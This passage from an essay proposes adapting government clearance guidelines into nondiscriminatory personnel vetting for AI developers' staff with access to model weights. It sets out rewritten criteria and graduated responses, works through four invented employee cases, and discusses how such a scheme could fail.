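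This is a better starting point than having everyone fill out a form, because it reserves the most intrusive questions for the jobs that justify them. Khawam and Schnabel suggest weighing foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability, but do not list allegiance.

But the proposal is about foreign employees, because it is meant to help companies comply with export law while keeping foreign talent. It does not address an American who wants to sell the weights. The article's discussion of employment law deals mainly with California's rules on background reports. It does not cover national-origin discrimination or the state's protection of political activity, which are the largest legal obstacles to copying Guidelines B and A. A company that made only light changes to the guidelines, such as replacing "United States" with its own name, would still face both obstacles.

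### The rewritten criteria

The table below illustrates a heavier adaptation. No company is known to use it, and nobody has tested it. It would apply only to sensitive roles, and to everyone in them, including executives.

| Core of the guideline | Private version | What the private version drops |
|---|---|---|
| A, allegiance: support for acts against the United States, or association or sympathy with people who commit them or use illegal means against a government | A duty not to steal, sabotage or disclose protected assets. An act, a preparation or a stated intent breaches it | Loyalty to any country, sympathy, association and political opinion |
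| B, foreign influence: relatives, contacts, money or property abroad that divide loyalty or allow pressure | A duty to disclose conflicts of interest and any pressure, foreign or domestic. Everyone in the role answers the same questions | The presumption against people with family in hostile countries, and the need to outweigh it with deep ties in the United States |
| C, foreign preference: acts that favor another country, especially if they conflict with US interests or the person hides them | A duty to declare outside work and payment. Undeclared work, undeclared payment or concealment breaches it | Citizenship, passports, voting abroad and past military service |

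The first duty follows from the earlier comparison of loyalty to a country, an employer and a specific obligation. It needs a written list of protected assets, or a manager could stretch it to cover an embarrassing memo. Reports to regulators and other lawful disclosures are not breaches. A preparation is a step that makes sense mainly as part of a theft or sabotage, such as asking a colleague how to switch off logging on the server that holds the weights. Stated intent means that someone says they will carry out the theft or sabotage themselves. Predicting or hoping that somebody will leak the weights one day does not count.

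Anthropic's planned decoys fit this duty well. If someone opens a file of fake weights that their job gave them no reason to look for, a reviewer can examine that act whatever the person's politics. The person may have opened the file because of a typing error, so the reviewer should treat it as a reason to start an inquiry rather than as proof of wrongdoing.

For the second duty, the company might ask whether anyone has offered the employee money for information about work, whether anyone is threatening the employee or a person close to them, and whether the employee or their household would profit if a competitor got the weights. A man from Ohio who owes $80,000 to a violent lender has more to report than most immigrants. The company also asks whether employees expect such pressure, because it can prepare for a threat only if it hears about it early. Answering yes to that question does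 not by itself count against an employee.

Without a list of relatives and countries, the company will miss some cases. An employee may not realize that a friendly former professor is collecting information, whereas a trained adjudicator who saw the professor's name and institute might. A developer could catch more of these cases, though not all, by briefing staff on how recruiters work, with examples from several countries.

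Outside work is the simplest of the three criteria because it requires the fewest judgments about character. Employees must declare domestic jobs as well as foreign ones, and the company can refuse permission for any that would do harm.

The nine factors for judging conduct and the credit for voluntary reporting carry over with little change, but the Security Executive Agent's rule on doubt needs limits. The rule would be dangerous in a company that cannot search government records and so will often be in doubt. The company could take temporary precautions when in doubt, but remove someone from a role only for an established breach or a conflict that no precaution can manage.

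### Five responses

A clearance is close to an all-or-nothing decision, although SEAD 4 allows warnings and exceptions. A company controls its own systems, so it can respond in smaller steps:

- **No action.** The reviewer records that the disclosure raises no concern, and tells the employee.
- **A conflict plan.** The employee and the company agree in writing how to handle a specific conflict. An engineer whose husband works for a competitor might stay out of decisions about that competitor's products.
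- **Narrower access.** The employee loses access to particular assets, such as the weights of one unreleased model, and keeps the rest of the job.
- **Two-person approval.** The employee needs a colleague's approval for actions that others in the role may take alone, such as changing access permissions.
- **Removal from the role.** The employee loses all sensitive access and moves to other work, or leaves if the breach is serious enough.

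Copying model weights should require two people's approval no matter who asks, as it already does at Anthropic. Requiring two-person approval in response to a concern about an employee therefore makes a difference only if it covers other actions too.

Each restriction should lapse on a set date unless the reviewer renews it and gives reasons. The last three responses should come with the right to written reasons and an internal appeal. Smaller steps are still subject to discrimination law, but they make mistakes less harmful to the employee and to the company, which might otherwise lose a good engineer over a misunderstanding.

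The following four employees are invented. All of them work in sensitive roles at the same developer in San Francisco.

### A researcher with parents in China

A 38-year-old researcher on the training team became a US citizen in 2021. When the company asks everyone on the team about pressure, she writes that nobody has approached her, but that her parents live in Nanjing and she would be frightened for them if somebody did. She calls them every Sunday. She has no money, property or work abroad.

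DOHA would probably deny her a clearance, since the mechanical engineer with parents in China lost a case with similar facts. Under the rewritten criteria she has no conflict of interest and is under no pressure, so the developer has nothing to mitigate and takes no action. She gets the same briefing as her colleagues on what to do if someone approaches her family, including the name of a person she can call at night.

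The company has some grounds for accepting a risk here that the government would refuse. Coercion was a rare motive in Herbig's espionage cases, and the two-person rule limits what the researcher could do even if someone threatened her parents. A defender of the DOHA approach could reply that the rule fails if she persuades or deceives the second person, and that a stolen model cannot be recovered. But both points apply to every employee on the team, so a company that found the remaining risk intolerable should give fewer people access to the weights.

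The legal risk is very low as long as the company takes no action against her. If it moved her to another team because of her parents, she could sue for national origin discrimination, and her honest answer would be the main evidence against it.

A government investigator might have known whether a Chinese intelligence service had taken an interest in the researcher's group, but the company can't find that out by itself. If the FBI warned the company, or if she reported that officials had visited her parents, the company could reasonably narrow her access for a few weeks while they both got advice. She should know beforehand that she won't lose her job for reporting a visit.

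### An engineer who argues for open weights

One of her colleagues has written six essays arguing that AI developers should publish their weights, and has spoken in support of a bill that would require it. He has followed every access rule for three years.

The security team should again take no action. It should not keep copies of the essays in his file or even ask him to explain them, because asking would treat an opinion as something he needs to mitigate. The only legal risk is overreacting, because campaigning for a bill is clearly political activity, which California law protects.

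A security officer could object that the engineer has a motive that most of his colleagues lack. He may be slightly more likely to leak a model than someone who thinks open weights are a terrible idea, though no study has measured this. But an employee planning a leak has good reason to keep quiet about the subject, so a company that watched the essayists would mostly watch the wrong people. Access logs and the two-person rule work equally well whether or not a leaker has written about the subject.

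A government investigator would have little to add, except perhaps a question about who pays for the engineer's conference trips. If a foundation paid him $5,000 for a speech, he would have to declare it, as anyone else would with outside income. A conflict-of-interest plan would probably be enough, such as an agreement not to discuss unreleased models in paid talks.

### An engineer who would copy the weights

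Another engineer, who maintains the model's safeguards, writes in a company chat that he would copy the weights and give them to journalists if the company ever sold the model for mass surveillance. Eleven colleagues react with a thumbs-up.

He has named the asset, the act and himself as the person who would carry it out, so this is a stated intent rather than an argument about policy. His condition does not remove the problem, because he alone would decide when it had been met. The colleagues who reacted with a thumbs-up have stated no such intent, and the company should leave them out of it.

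The security team should suspend his access to the weights that day, keep him on full pay, and talk to him within a day or two. What happens next depends largely on what he says. He may have been angry about a news story and never thought about it again. He may not have known that he could take such a concern to the state Attorney General or a federal agency without touching the weights. Companies can make that route easier to see. In March 2026, Anthropic published a policy that expands the channels for reporting violations of its scaling policy, bans retaliation and lets employees make informal inquiries first.

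If he withdraws the statement and the reviewer believes him, requiring two-person approval for a year seems about right. If he stands by it, the company should remove him from the role, though it need not fire him. A security program can't rely on someone who would keep the duty only while he agreed with management.

The best objection to acting on his message is that he was honest. Someone who intends to take the weights and says nothing is more dangerous, and eleven colleagues will now learn to say nothing. That is a good reason to keep the response small and explain it to the team, but it doesn't justify ignoring the message. If he later did what he had announced, the company would have to explain why it had left his access unchanged.

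This case carries the highest legal risk of the four. If the message also reported a suspected violation of law, the engineer could claim retaliation under California's whistleblower statutes. The written reasons should therefore quote the sentence about copying the weights and omit his criticism of the company. The reviewer should send that criticism to someone who can look into it.

A government investigator could have asked his former colleagues whether he had ever carried out a threat like this. The developer can also ask them, but is less likely to get a full answer.

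### An undeclared job in Munich

The fourth employee runs the computing clusters the company uses to train its models. For 14 months, a software company in Munich has paid him €2,000 a month as a technical adviser. In January he signed the yearly declaration that he had no outside work. In May a colleague notices his photograph on the Munich company's website.

The security team suspends his access and checks his logs back to the month the job began. It finds no unusual copying. He says he advised only on cooling systems and thought the form covered only work for competitors. He hands over his contract and invoices.

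His cooperation and the clean logs count in his favor. Correcting the declaration doesn't, because he did it only after the company confronted him. Whether his explanation is plausible depends on the wording of the form. If the wording was "conflicting outside activities", he may have misread it in good faith, and narrower access for six months would be a fair response. If it was "any paid work for anyone else", he gave a false answer to a plain question, and the company should remove him from the role without having to show that he harmed anyone or preferred Germany to the United States.

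If he had declared the job at the start, the company would probably have approved it with a conflict plan. The scheme is deliberately much more lenient on people who declare an awkward job than on people who hide one, because otherwise people will hide such jobs.

The company has a strong legal position if it treats everyone alike, but a much weaker one if an American colleague hid a job in Denver the previous year and received only a warning. The reviewer should therefore check earlier cases before deciding.

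The contract and invoices he handed over show only the payments he chose to disclose. A government investigator could have compared his declaration with federal records and perhaps learned who really owns the Munich company. Some of this information might reach developers through the partnerships the White House authorized in NSPM-11, which may include sharing threat intelligence.

### How the scheme could fail

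The most likely failure is that the company punishes honest disclosure, perhaps without meaning to. For example, a nervous reviewer might narrow an engineer's access after she reports a strange consulting offer. Her team hears about it, and nobody reports the next one. One sign of this would be a fall in reports while the number of employees stayed the same or grew. The company could also compare how it treated people who reported a problem themselves with how it treated people whose similar problem came out in another way. If the first group fares no better, employees have no reason to come forward.

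A company can test this. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* calls for periodic "personnel integrity testing" but doesn't describe it. A security team might send 50 employees a fake offer of paid consulting and count how many report it. If 30 report it one year and only 12 the next, something has gone wrong. The company should tell staff that it runs such tests and should not punish those who merely ignore the message, because otherwise the test will destroy the trust it is meant to measure.

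The scheme could also drift into judging opinions. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce text from NIST, the US standards institute, that recommends using personnel records to find insider threats, because disgruntled behavior and conflicts with colleagues often precede insider crimes. At an AI developer, the person in conflict with colleagues may be the one who thinks the next model is unsafe. An outsider could read the anonymized decisions once a year and check whether each one identifies the act, preparation, stated intent, conflict or concealment behind it. A decision that only labels the employee, as "hostile" or "not aligned with our mission" for example, is a sign of drift. So is a cluster of new reviews in the weeks after employees sign an open letter.

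Reviewers may reintroduce nationality as a factor without noticing. Suppose that 300 people hold sensitive roles, 60 of them have close family in China, and the company restricts 6 people in a year. If family in China made no difference, about 1 of the 6 would come from that group, and a year with 4 or more would occur only about once in 60 years. Such a year would be a good reason to compare their files with those of people who disclosed similar things about other countries. It would not prove bias, since those people might have concealed jobs or reported real threats. With so few cases, though, a mild bias could continue for many years before anyone could detect it in the numbers.

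Executives are another weak point. A chief executive who wants a copy of the weights can put pressure on both people who must approve it, and a security officer may hesitate to send a questionnaire about debts to the person who sets her salary. Executives tend to have the most outside investments, so if nobody above the rank of director has ever had a conflict plan, the company is probably not applying the criteria to them. The board could have an outside firm review the executives.

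Finally, the vetting may make everyone careless. Managers who trust the staff will add people to the access list to save time, and approvers will stop reading what they approve. The company can detect both in its own records. The list might grow from 300 to 500 names in a year without a new project to explain it, or the second person might typically approve requests within four seconds, which is too fast to provide the check that the two-person rule requires.
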